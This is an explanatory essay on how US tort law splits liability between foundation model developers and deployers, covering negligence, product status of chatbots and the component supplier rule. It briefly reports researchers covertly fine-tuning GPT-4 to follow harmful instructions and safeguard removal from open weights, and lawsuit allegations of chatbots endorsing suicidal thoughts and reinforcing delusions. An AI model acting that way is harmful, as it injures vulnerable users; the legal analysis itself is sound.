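# How tort law divides liability between foundation model developers and deployers

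## Foundation models, deployers and the basic rules of tort

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on broad data, that can underlie many products. A few companies train the most capable ones, and thousands of others build on them and sell the result as a customer-service agent, a coding tool or a medical app. The developer is the firm that trains the model and supplies it to others. The deployer is the firm that builds a product on the model, or uses the model in its business, and makes it available to the people it affects. When the product injures someone, tort law (the rules on compensation for wrongful injury) determines whether the victim can recover from the developer, the deployer or both.

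Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, through which businesses use and modify OpenAI's models, grew from just over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). Often more than two parties contribute to an AI product. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, a second adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the patient data for the adaptation.

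### How a model reaches the public

A model consists mostly of its weights, a vast array of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and the model uses them to turn an input into an output. Whoever holds the weights can run, copy and alter the model. But some of a product's behaviour comes from outside the weights. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, and the tools that a firm can connect to it, such as web search. A deployer can often write its own prompt and choose its own tools without access to the weights.

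The simplest route to users is the developer's own app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. One firm trains the model, writes the system prompt, runs the servers and deals with the user, so it is both developer and deployer. It can monitor conversations, replace the model and suspend accounts.

A wrapped model involves a second firm, the deployer, which builds its own software, instructions and interface around a model it leaves unchanged. The deployer's software sends text to the developer's servers over an application programming interface (API) and receives the model's answer. The deployer knows its customers and decides what they see on the screen, but it has no access to the model's weights. The developer can monitor traffic for suspicious patterns, require proof of identity before unlocking certain capabilities, and cut the deployer off, but it may know very little about what happens to answers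 after they leave its servers.

The developer also decides how long a model stays available. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialised variants, but it may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten all of these periods. A deployer whose model is being retired must move its product to a different model and test it again. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an upstream change can break a downstream product or make it behave unexpectedly, and that the downstream firm may be unable to undo the effect.

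Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its behaviour. Some developers fine-tune models for deployers on the developers' own servers. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads example prompts with the answers it wants (at least ten, though OpenAI recommends starting with fifty good ones), and OpenAI updates the weights. OpenAI then tests the new model in 13 safety categories, including self-harm, violence and illicit conduct, and blocks it from use if too many answers in any category fail. One category covers advice that violates OpenAI's policies, but none covers factual accuracy as such, and OpenAI tells customers to evaluate the model for their own use.

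The deployer chooses what the model learns, while the developer performs the training and holds the resulting model. The developer's tests can miss problems. Williams and colleagues cite one experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the API until it followed harmful instructions, and another in which ordinary, harmless training data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards.

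OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Existing customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January 2027, but their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. Google Cloud still offers supervised fine-tuning of Gemini models, and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists both Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. AWS hosts the training for Claude 3 Haiku but did not develop the model, so there is a third firm between developer and deployer.

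With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and alter them. The deployer fine-tunes its copy on hardware it chooses, so the developer cannot monitor, correct or recall that copy, even if it later discovers a serious flaw. Ramakrishnan adds that a person with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The deployer can inspect the weights directly, which it cannot do over an API, and Williams and colleagues suggest that it may therefore be better placed to find and fix the risks of its own changes. It still may not know what the original training data contained, because developers often publish the weights without the data or the documentation.

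| Route | Who can see what | Who can change what | Who can switch off what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer: weights and conversations | Developer: everything | Developer: the model or any account |
| Wrapped model | Developer: weights and API traffic. Deployer: its prompt, tools and customers | Developer: weights. Deployer: prompt, tools, interface | Developer: the model or the deployer's access. Deployer: its own product |
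| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | As for a wrapped model; the developer also holds the uploaded data and its own test results | Deployer: the training examples, prompt and tools. Developer: weights | Developer: the tuned model, before or after launch. Deployer: its own product |
| Fine-tuning of downloaded weights | Deployer: weights and all use of its copy. Developer: nothing after the download | Deployer: everything in its copy | Deployer: its copy. Developer: nothing already downloaded |

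Fine-tuning also makes it harder to find out who caused a fault. Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, because different combinations of base model and added training could have produced the same behaviour. An investigator therefore can't tell from the finished model alone where a fault came from. One who still has the base model can put the same question to both models and compare the answers, but this gets harder once the developer has retired the base model.

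### State law and the Restatements

American tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes for it: to compensate people for wrongful injuries, to deter harmful conduct and sometimes to punish. State legislatures and Congress have added statutes, but the rules on negligence and defective products still differ from state to state.

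Lawyers cope with this variety partly through the Restatements, which are summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of scholars, practising lawyers and judges. Appointed experts called reporters draft each Restatement, and the Institute's council and members vote on it. The American Law Institute (2025) describes the aim as setting out the law "as it presently stands or might appropriately be stated by a court", which leaves the drafters some room to improve on what courts have done. A Restatement is not binding on a court unless that court adopts it. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to adopt the Institute's 1998 Restatement on products liability, though it acknowledged that some of the Restatement's principles had informed its reasoning.

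No Restatement covers AI. The American Law Institute announced a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, but it chose to write Principles, which it addresses mainly to legislatures, agencies and private parties. Mark Geistfeld, one of the project's two reporters, explained in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that there were not yet enough decided cases to restate. He listed responsibility along the "multi-layered supply chain" among the hard questions. The other reporter, Ramakrishnan, argues in an article that negligence should be the main basis of developers' liability.

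### Negligence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone else. In Ramakrishnan's reading of current law, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. The plaintiff must prove all of its elements.

The first is duty, a legal obligation to take care towards the plaintiff, which does not come from a contract. According to an article in Lawfare, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Products were an exception in the nineteenth century, when a person hurt by a defective product could generally sue only the party who had sold it to them. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the change to *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a New York case about a car. After that case, a driver or a pedestrian struck by the car could sue the manufacturer, which previously only the dealership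 could do. A developer can likewise owe a duty to a patient who has never heard of it.

The duty of care in negligence is broad for bodily injury and property damage, but much narrower for lost money or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan argues that if a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, existing negligence doctrine gives the customer no claim against the developer.

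The next element is breach, which means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The plaintiff ordinarily has to identify something the firm did or failed to do, such as skipping a test that a careful firm would have run. A bad answer from a model is not enough by itself. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has plainly malfunctioned, courts should let the jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone.

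The breach must also be both a factual and a proximate cause of the injury. It is a factual cause if the injury would not have happened but for the breach. More than one firm's breach can meet this test. If better training by the developer would have prevented an error, and a simple check by the deployer would have caught it, both failures are factual causes of the harm, and the court has to work out each firm's share of the damages. Proximate cause limits liability to harm with a sufficiently direct connection to the breach, which in practice usually means harm of a kind that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.

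Last, the plaintiff must have suffered damage that the law recognises. Compensatory damages cover financial losses such as medical bills, and can also cover pain and suffering. Courts may add punitive damages when the defendant's conduct was especially bad. Some states cap compensatory or punitive damages.

### Strict liability and the three defects

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Under strict products liability, the plaintiff must show that the defendant sold the product and was in the business of selling such products, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. The doctrine applies only to products, and whether software or an AI model counts as one is still disputed.

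Product liability depends mainly on whether the product is "defective." According to a textbook on Open Casebook, a product that works exactly as it should can still hurt people, and its seller is not liable for that alone. The 1998 volume on products liability in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sorts defects into three kinds.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. Liability for such defects really is strict, so the maker pays even if its inspections were excellent. For a model, the nearest equivalent might be a copy of the weights corrupted in transfer. But a model that gives dangerous answers is usually the one its developer meant to ship, and Ramakrishnan doubts that such flaws fit the category of manufacturing defects.

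A design defect is a flaw in the product's design, so every unit has it. Most courts apply some form of risk-utility test, under which the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. The 1998 Restatement also requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk while keeping the benefits. Sharkey reports that few courts have adopted this stricter test. With a model, the parties would argue about choices such as the training data or the safeguards around medical questions.

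A warning defect is a failure to tell people about risks that are not obvious, and most courts ask whether the warnings were reasonable. When a deployer stands between the developer and the user, it matters both what the developer told the deployer about the model's weaknesses and what the deployer told the user.

Courts judge designs by risk and utility, and warnings by reasonableness, so "strict" liability for these two kinds of defect is close to negligence. The main difference is that courts examine the firm's conduct in a negligence case and the product itself in a products liability case.

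### A running example: the medicines assistant

Suppose a firm, the deployer, sells an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The assistant uses a model from a separate developer, with which the patient has no contract. A patient asks how much of a medicine to take, the assistant gives a wrong dose, and the patient follows it and suffers a lasting injury. The loss is $10 million, all of it compensatory: medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. This example has four versions.

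(a) The model is wrapped. The deployer accesses it through the developer's API and has written the system prompt and the patient-facing interface. The weights are the same for all of the developer's customers.

(b) The deployer has fine-tuned the model on the developer's servers. The deployer uploaded example questions about medicines with the answers it wanted, and the developer ran the training. The tuned model passed the developer's general safety tests, which did not check doses.

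(c) The deployer downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on its own machines. The developer does not know that the assistant exists.

(d) The deployer wraps the model, as in (a), but sells the assistant only to hospital pharmacists, who check each answer before any patient receives it. A pharmacist misses the error and passes the dose on. Employers are ordinarily liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the hospital that employs the pharmacist is a possible third defendant.

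## Whether a model counts as a product

A lawyer for the injured patient has to decide early whether to call the assistant and the model inside it products or services. Negligence law covers both, but strict liability covers only products. The section of the 1998 Restatement on component parts, which sets out when the supplier of a part is liable for harm caused by the finished product, also covers only products. A court therefore has to decide whether the model is a product before it can ask whether the model was a defective component.

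According to an April 2026 survey of the cases by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, plaintiffs who sue over a model as a product can challenge its training goals and any missing safeguards, while in suits that treat it as a service, the provider is often judged by the standards of a profession such as medicine. The firm thinks treating a model as a service favors defendants, though they can still be held liable.

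### The Restatement's definition

Section 19 of the Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption." Other things, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods. A model's weights are a computer file, so a plaintiff will usually have to rely on this looser part of the definition.

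In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an algorithm was not a product under section 19. New Jersey courts used the algorithm to estimate whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released before trial. New Jersey's product liability statute does not define "product", and both sides accepted section 19 as the test, according to the American Law Institute's *Third Circuit Turns to Restatement 3rd of Torts in Products Liability Claim* (2020). One of the court's reasons was that the algorithm was not distributed commercially. A developer that charges deployers for access to its model can't make that argument. The opinion is also unpublished, so it does not bind later panels of the same court.

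When the definition gives no clear answer, courts applying the Restatement look to the policies behind strict liability. Sharkey adds that the Restatement treats mass-marketed software as a good and custom software as a service. Courts reached different results in older cases about printed information. In one, people fell severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and a federal appeals court rejected their product claim because the ideas in a book are not a product. The same court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because a pilot uses their technical data directly. An answer from the medicines assistant, which gives a patient a dose to take, looks more like a chart than a book.

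### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major ruling on a chatbot built on a foundation model was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies makes Character A.I., an app that lets users talk to invented personalities. The company ran the app on its own language model, so it was both developer and deployer.

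The court had not yet heard evidence and had to take the complaint's allegations as true. According to the complaint, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and also to one presented as a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He spent more time alone, quit his basketball team and later began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages with his favourite character and killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

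The defendants argued that Character A.I. was a service. Garcia replied that it had features of both a product and a service. Florida follows an older Restatement that does not define "product" and gives only examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, so the court turned to decisions about other software. It relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The Florida trial court in that case held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from any idea in it.

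Some of Garcia's allegations concerned the content of the conversations, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Garcia also alleged that the app was defectively designed because it did not check ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. The court held that Character A.I. was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." It reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects."

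Ramakrishnan reads the case as holding that chatbots are products, but the order's wording covers only claims about the design of one app. The court did not need to classify the model separately from the app. However, *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) describes how the court also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. No appeals court reviewed the order. Character Technologies and Google settled with Garcia and the plaintiffs in four related suits in January 2026, according to AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*.

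### Can a court separate the app from its ideas?

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the court's line illusory because nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does, and a chatbot produces words. He also regards an app's design as part of its maker's expression, so the First Amendment's protection of speech should cover design choices too. He adds that the government cannot constitutionally require age checks online, so their absence can't be a defect. That argument has weakened since he made it, because in June 2025, a month after the *Garcia* ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. Goldman would adopt a simpler rule, under which intangible things are never products.

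For some defects, a court can answer the main objection by asking whether the plaintiff would have the same complaint if the words on the screen were different. The pedestrian in *Brookes* would, because the app made the driver look away from the road whatever its messages said. A complaint about the lack of an age check would also stay the same. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reads *Garcia* similarly, as part of a trend towards judging software by its function and design.

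A patient who sues over a wrong dose in a model's answer is complaining about content, so the patient's lawyer would have to recast the claim as one about a missing design feature, such as a check against a table of safe doses or a referral to a pharmacist. Under *Garcia*'s reasoning, a court might allow that claim, because the error could reach the patient only if the check was missing. But some design choice lies behind every sentence a model produces, so the same reasoning would allow almost any claim about content, much as Goldman fears. It might be simpler for a court to follow the aeronautical chart cases and hold that precise technical data, sold for people to act on, is a product even though it is information, a possibility *Garcia* left open.

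### Rulings and lawsuits since Garcia

Courts remain divided over whether apps are products. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's app was a product. In 2023, a federal court and a state court in California disagreed about social media platforms. The federal court went through the platforms feature by feature, asking whether each feature was more like a tangible good or an idea, and let product liability claims proceed. The state court held that the platforms were not products, partly because each user sees something different, but it allowed negligence claims.

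The state litigation led to a trial, *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, in which a 20-year-old woman blamed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for her addiction and depression. On 25 March 2026 the jury found for her, holding that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms. Epstein Becker Green describes this as a jury applying product liability logic to an algorithm, but the plaintiff won on negligence without needing the platforms to count as products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* treats the status of platform features under California product law as still unsettled.

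Lawsuits over chatbots far outnumber rulings. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), deals with how the courts will manage the cases and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. A federal ruling in April 2026 was also procedural. It allowed a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself to continue alongside a state case about the same deaths.

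In May 2026, Google asked a federal court in California to dismiss a father's suit over the suicide of his son, who had used its Gemini chatbot. Google argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has focused on foreseeability and duty in a Florida suit over a university shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. As of early December 2026, neither court appears to have ruled on whether the chatbot is a product.

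Other plaintiffs describe ChatGPT as more like a professional service. In a suit filed in March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, because a person without a lawyer used ChatGPT to conduct litigation against the insurer. In an October 2026 suit that resembles the medicines assistant example, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. If a court accepts the comparison to a professional service, it may judge ChatGPT's answer by what a competent professional would have advised.

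### Should negligence or product liability lead?

Ramakrishnan argues that product liability would leave large gaps even if every court called models products. It applies only when a firm sells a product or otherwise distributes it commercially, and developers can cause harm without doing either. A developer that publishes its weights with no commercial motive is almost certainly not covered, though the answer is arguable if it publishes them to help sell something else. Private access leaves another gap, since a developer might lend an unreleased model to an outside tester, where a malicious insider steals and misuses it.

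Internal use also falls outside the rule. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model to promote its other chatbots on message boards. The model validates a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no product liability claim because the developer never sold or distributed the model, but he can still sue for negligence.

Courts could stretch "distribution" to cover such cases, but product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who built a free app on a free model could then be liable for the model's defects along with its developer.

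Ramakrishnan also worries that treating a model as a product directs a jury's attention to its design rather than the developer's conduct. California's standard instruction on design defects asks jurors to consider the cost and feasibility of a safer design. But developers do not design weights in the ordinary sense, since training finds them by automated trial and error. The plaintiff's complaint may be that the developer tested too little or that its staff failed to review suspicious use, which a question about alternative designs addresses only indirectly.

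Product liability law also developed around the buyer. One federal appeals court dismissed a claim by people injured when a third party turned fertiliser into a weapon, because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court could dismiss a claim by victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model for the same reason. A plaintiff can often sue in both product liability and negligence, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. In a case against General Motors, a California appeals court held that a jury could not find a car's design sound and also find the company negligent in designing it.

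Sharkey, by contrast, argues for applying product liability to AI. Developers' practices are often opaque, and a product claim lets the plaintiff focus on the defect rather than the developer's conduct. Lawsuits also reveal information about risk. Drug makers keep monitoring their drugs after approval partly because patients can sue them, and Sharkey expects product liability to have a similar effect on AI developers while regulators work out their own standards.

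Sharkey argues that courts should look at mass production and the risk of widespread harm rather than at whether software is tangible. Under this approach, ChatGPT would be a product because every user gets the same underlying code. A model fine-tuned on one law firm's documents to imitate its style might be a service. Sharkey also suggests that courts could skip the classification and assign liability to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could most easily have prevented the harm. The *Brookes* court came close to this when it emphasised that Lyft was best placed to control the risk from its app.

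Ramakrishnan accepts that the case against the product label is not decisive, and the gaps he identifies matter much more for stolen or internal models than for the medicines assistant. The deployer sells the assistant commercially, and the developer also supplies its model commercially in versions (a), (b) and (d). In (c), whether the supply is commercial depends on why the developer published the weights. Negligence still looks like the safer basis for a claim, because it applies however a court classifies the model, and *K.G.M.* is evidence that a jury will find negligence in a software design. The product label helps most when the plaintiff can show that the software was defective but cannot prove who was careless.

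### If the app is a product and the model is a service

A court could also decide that the assistant is a product while the model behind it is a service. That would favour the developer.

In version (a), the deployer offers the same app to every patient, much as Lyft offers its app to every driver. The developer never hands over a copy of the model, so it could argue that it sells access to computing rather than a product. The best reply is Sharkey's point about mass production, since all of the developer's customers use the same weights. That reply is weaker in version (b), where the developer trained a variant of the model for one deployer.

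If the developer's argument succeeded, the patient could bring a strict liability claim only against the deployer, which would be liable for the defect even if it originated in the model. To recover from the developer, the patient would have to prove negligence, and the developer would hold much of the evidence. If the patient proved that the assistant was defective but couldn't prove that the developer was careless, the deployer would owe the full $10 million and the developer would owe the patient nothing. The deployer might recover some of the money if its contract with the developer allowed it. If the deployer were insolvent and uninsured, the patient might get nothing.

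In version (d), whether the model counts as a product would matter less to the hospital. Courts have long treated the work of professionals such as doctors as a service, so the patient's claim over the pharmacist's missed check would probably be for negligence either way.

This split would not match how much control each developer has over the risk. A developer that publishes its model's weights supplies something more like a good, but it has far less control afterwards than one that keeps the model on its own servers and can argue that it provides a service. Sharkey's cheapest-cost-avoider test would often put more responsibility on the developer that kept control.

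## The component supplier rule in earlier cases

When a non-defective part is built into a dangerous product, American courts usually hold the maker of the product liable, not the maker of the part. This is the component supplier rule, also called the component parts doctrine or, for materials such as steel and plastic, the raw material supplier defence. In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, Drowota (2001), writing for the Tennessee Supreme Court, cited about thirty decisions from around the country and found that every court that had considered the rule had adopted it.

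The maker of a finished product is liable for all of it, including the parts it bought, so a victim who can collect from that maker has little reason to sue a supplier. Mansfield (1995), in *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability*, lists the situations in which the supplier's liability matters. The maker may be insolvent, or the deadline for suing it may have passed. The maker may also be the victim's employer, which workers' compensation law usually protects from a tort suit.

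The maker may also seek reimbursement from the supplier. In one Texas case, a driver sued the maker of his garbage truck after it rolled over, and the truck maker sought to recover from the company that made the seat. According to *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, the Texas Supreme Court rejected the truck maker's claim in 2004. The driver's expert had testified that the seat was not defective, and the truck maker had chosen it.

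### Two routes to liability

Section 5 of the 1998 Restatement applies to any firm in the business of selling or distributing components, including raw materials. The supplier is liable if its component is defective in itself and the defect causes the harm. A component can be defective in the same ways as a finished product, through a manufacturing flaw, a bad design or a missing warning. Fischer (2002) gives two clear examples in *Product Liability*: a truck tyre with a flaw that causes a blowout, and a contaminated ingredient in processed food.

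A supplier of a sound component can also be liable, but the plaintiff has to prove more. The supplier must have substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product. The integration must have made that product defective, and the defect must have caused the harm. A supplier that worked closely with its customer is therefore not liable if the integration did not cause the product's defect.

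The Restatement justifies the rule in comment a on the ground that it would be "unjust and inefficient" to hold a supplier liable only because a customer used a sound component badly. The supplier would have to scrutinise a product it had no role in developing, and would need enough expertise to review the decisions of the company already responsible for that product.

Comment e gives examples of substantial participation. The maker of the finished product may invite the supplier to design a component that will perform specifically as part of that product, or to help modify the product to accept the component. The supplier may also play a substantial role in deciding which component best suits the product. But a supplier does not substantially participate merely by designing a component to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it. The component itself might look the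 same in either case. The difference seems to depend on who worked out how it would function in the finished product.

### Davis v. Komatsu: how much participation is enough?

In 1994 Sharp installed a new press line at its microwave oven factory in Memphis. Another company, Orii, drew up the layout to Sharp's specifications. The line used six 200-ton presses made by Komatsu, with robots moving the metal between them. Sharp bought and installed a light curtain for each press, according to the trial judge, McCalla (1999), in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corp*. A light curtain is a safety device that stops the line if anything breaks its infrared beam. But the robot that unloaded the last press stood in the path of the beam, so the line could run only with that light curtain switched off.

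McArthur Davis, who was 25, had worked at the factory for about three months when he noticed the line was producing misshapen parts. He stopped it and told a technician, who cleared a piece of scrap and went back to the master control panel. Davis reached into the last press to remove another piece. He had learned on the job that the presses could not start while he was working inside the light curtain. The technician restarted the line. An alarm sounded, but Davis said he did not hear it, and the press crushed his dominant hand. He lost three fingers and half his thumb.

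Davis settled with Orii and continued his suit against Komatsu. His expert said his criticism was of the line and not of the press on its own. McCalla ruled for Komatsu without a trial, because the press was not defective and he saw no evidence that Komatsu had helped to design the line. On appeal, the federal court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law included the component supplier rule and, if so, what its limits were.

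The Tennessee court adopted section 5 and used comment e as the guide to its limits. No state statute dealt directly with suppliers that help integrate their components into a product, so Drowota reasoned from a related statute that excuses a manufacturer if an unforeseeable later change makes its safe product dangerous. A supplier that helps with the integration can foresee the changes, so it does not deserve the same excuse. He also relied on an older case in which bleachers collapsed under a spectator. The lumber supplier was not liable because it did not know the buyer was building bleachers and had not recommended the inferior grade of wood.

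The court did not decide whether Komatsu itself was liable, and the case went back to the federal appeals court. There, *Davis v. Komatsu American Industries Corp* (Jones, 2001) reversed the ruling in Komatsu's favour. The wiring of Komatsu's presses let them take commands from Orii's controls, and a Komatsu technician testified that the two companies had discussed the integration before installation. The appeals court held that a jury could find from this evidence that Komatsu had substantially participated in the integration. A jury could also find that the integration caused the injury, because joining the press to the unloading robot disabled the light curtain.

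This is thin evidence for a claim over a badly placed robot, since nothing in it suggests that Komatsu chose the robot or where to put it. An Ohio appeals court was stricter in a case about the seats in the Chrysler 300M. According to Porter Wright's *Ohio Court of Appeals reaffirms component parts doctrine*, the seat maker had communicated with Chrysler during development, but only about "the seat as a seat" and not about the car's overall design or how the car held cargo in place. The seat maker won without a trial. The two rulings are compatible if the outcome depends on what was discussed. A supplier is fairly safe discussing how its component works, but discussing how it connects to everything else may be enough to send the case to a jury.

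### Brewer v. PACCAR: a part with only one use

A supplier that takes no part in integrating its component can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature, especially if the component has only one use. PACCAR makes glider kits, which consist of the body and frame of a semi-truck. In 2015 a haulage firm, W&W Transport, bought a kit and added an engine, a transmission and an exhaust system. The finished truck had a forty-foot blind spot behind it, and the kit came without a rear window, backup alarm, backup camera or backup flashers. The next year a W&W driver reversed the truck at a construction site and killed a foreman, Rickey Brewer, who was standing behind it. Brewer's widow sued PACCAR, arguing that the kit was defective without those features.

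PACCAR replied that only the company that completes a truck has a duty to install safety features. Rush (2019), writing for a unanimous Indiana Supreme Court in *Brewer v. PACCAR, Inc*, disagreed. She accepted that a supplier has no such duty when the finished product could take several forms, the buyer chooses the form, and the supplier therefore cannot reasonably know which safety features to include. An earlier Indiana case about part of a grain-handling system met those conditions. But a glider kit can only become a truck, every truck reverses at some point, and the blind spot was already there when the kit left PACCAR.

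Rush drew on a federal case about a man who dived headfirst into an above-ground swimming pool and was severely injured. The pool's replacement liner had no depth markers. Its maker argued that a liner is harmless until someone puts it in a pool and adds water. The federal court held that this did not matter, because the maker knew the liner would go into a pool "and nothing else" and could foresee the danger.

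The Indiana court held that the maker of a single-use component can avoid the duty as a matter of law in two ways. The maker can show that it offered the safety features and the buyer declined them, since the buyer knows best where the finished product will operate. In an earlier case, an electrician died in a metal crane basket after his employer had chosen not to buy an insulated one, and the basket's maker was not liable for that choice. Or the maker can show that the finished product is safe to use without the features.

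PACCAR proved neither. Its engineer said the features were available as options, but W&W denied receiving a list of options, and PACCAR had no purchase order or invoice to contradict it. PACCAR also argued that people near trucks can stop noticing backup alarms, but that did not explain why the other features were missing. It pointed out that a spotter should have guided the driver, but that did not show that a spotter alone would have made the truck safe. Rush sent the case back for a jury to decide and allowed PACCAR to argue there that W&W was a sophisticated buyer. A supplier in PACCAR's position could avoid much of this trouble by offering the features in writing and keeping the buyer's answer.

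### Raw materials and the jaw-implant cases

Teflon, unlike a glider kit, has many different uses. DuPont made it for industrial ones, from bearings in jet aircraft to non-stick frying pans. In the late 1960s Charles Homsy, a researcher at a Houston hospital, used it to develop a new implant material. He founded a company, Vitek, which later sold implants for the jaw joint. Each implant cost at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of Teflon. The Food and Drug Administration authorised their sale in 1983, but by the late 1980s it was clear that the Teflon layer was breaking into particles. Patients reported pain and damage to the surrounding bone.

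Vitek, the implant maker, went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. According to Bexis (2008), on the Drug and Device Law blog, DuPont had supplied Vitek with less than $100 worth of resin but became a defendant in 651 lawsuits.

In 1967 DuPont had warned Homsy's hospital that DuPont had not done the long-term studies needed for medical use, and that published reports showed pure Teflon implants wearing badly in load-bearing joints. It filled the hospital's orders only after the hospital signed a statement acknowledging the warnings and agreeing to rely on its own judgment. Homsy answered that he already knew the studies and that later research had solved the problems. In 1977 DuPont had him sign a similar statement for Vitek.

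A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in about 280 consolidated cases. Writing for the majority in *In re TMJ Implants*, Bowman (1996) held that Teflon was safe in many uses and that the defect lay in Vitek's decision to put it in a jaw joint. He considered it irrelevant whether DuPont could have foreseen this use, as the patients argued, because a duty based on foresight would force a supplier to keep an expert in every customer's line of business. He also rejected the argument that DuPont should have designed the material differently, since it would then no longer have been Teflon. The patients' negligence claim for failure to warn failed for the same reasons as their strict liability claims, so in this court the rule protected a supplier against both.

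Heaney, dissenting in *Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implant Recipients v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours & Co*, would have let a jury decide what DuPont knew. He agreed that suppliers should not have to research every possible use of a material. But the patients had evidence that DuPont already knew this Teflon was going into implants and could disintegrate in a load-bearing joint whatever the implant's design, so holding it responsible would not have required any research. His argument is weaker because DuPont had passed on the worrying studies and Homsy had dismissed them. Another warning to Vitek might have changed little, so an effective duty would probably have required DuPont to refuse to sell.

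DuPont stopped selling to Vitek in 1989 because it was concerned about lawsuits, and other suppliers left the market too. In the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, Congress found that courts had "very rarely" held suppliers of implant materials liable, but that suppliers had stopped providing some materials anyway, partly because of the cost of litigation. The component supplier rule evidently did not reassure suppliers when winning a case took years. The Act protects a supplier unless it also made or sold the implant, or its material failed to meet the agreed specifications. It also lets a supplier seek dismissal early, before the expensive exchange of evidence.

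### The cost of information

Mansfield, who had been one of DuPont's lawyers in the implant cases, offers the fullest economic defence of the rule. He argues that courts protect a supplier when four conditions hold: the supplier did not design the material for a particular kind of product, manufacturers of many different products can normally use it safely as a standard building block, another firm adapted it, and the danger comes from that firm's specialised use rather than from normal handling. He contrasts wheel rims with truck chassis. Courts have usually required rim suppliers to warn that a mismatched tyre or rim can explode, because this can happen on any vehicle, but they have generally not required chassis suppliers to warn about the dangers of each kind of truck a chassis can become.

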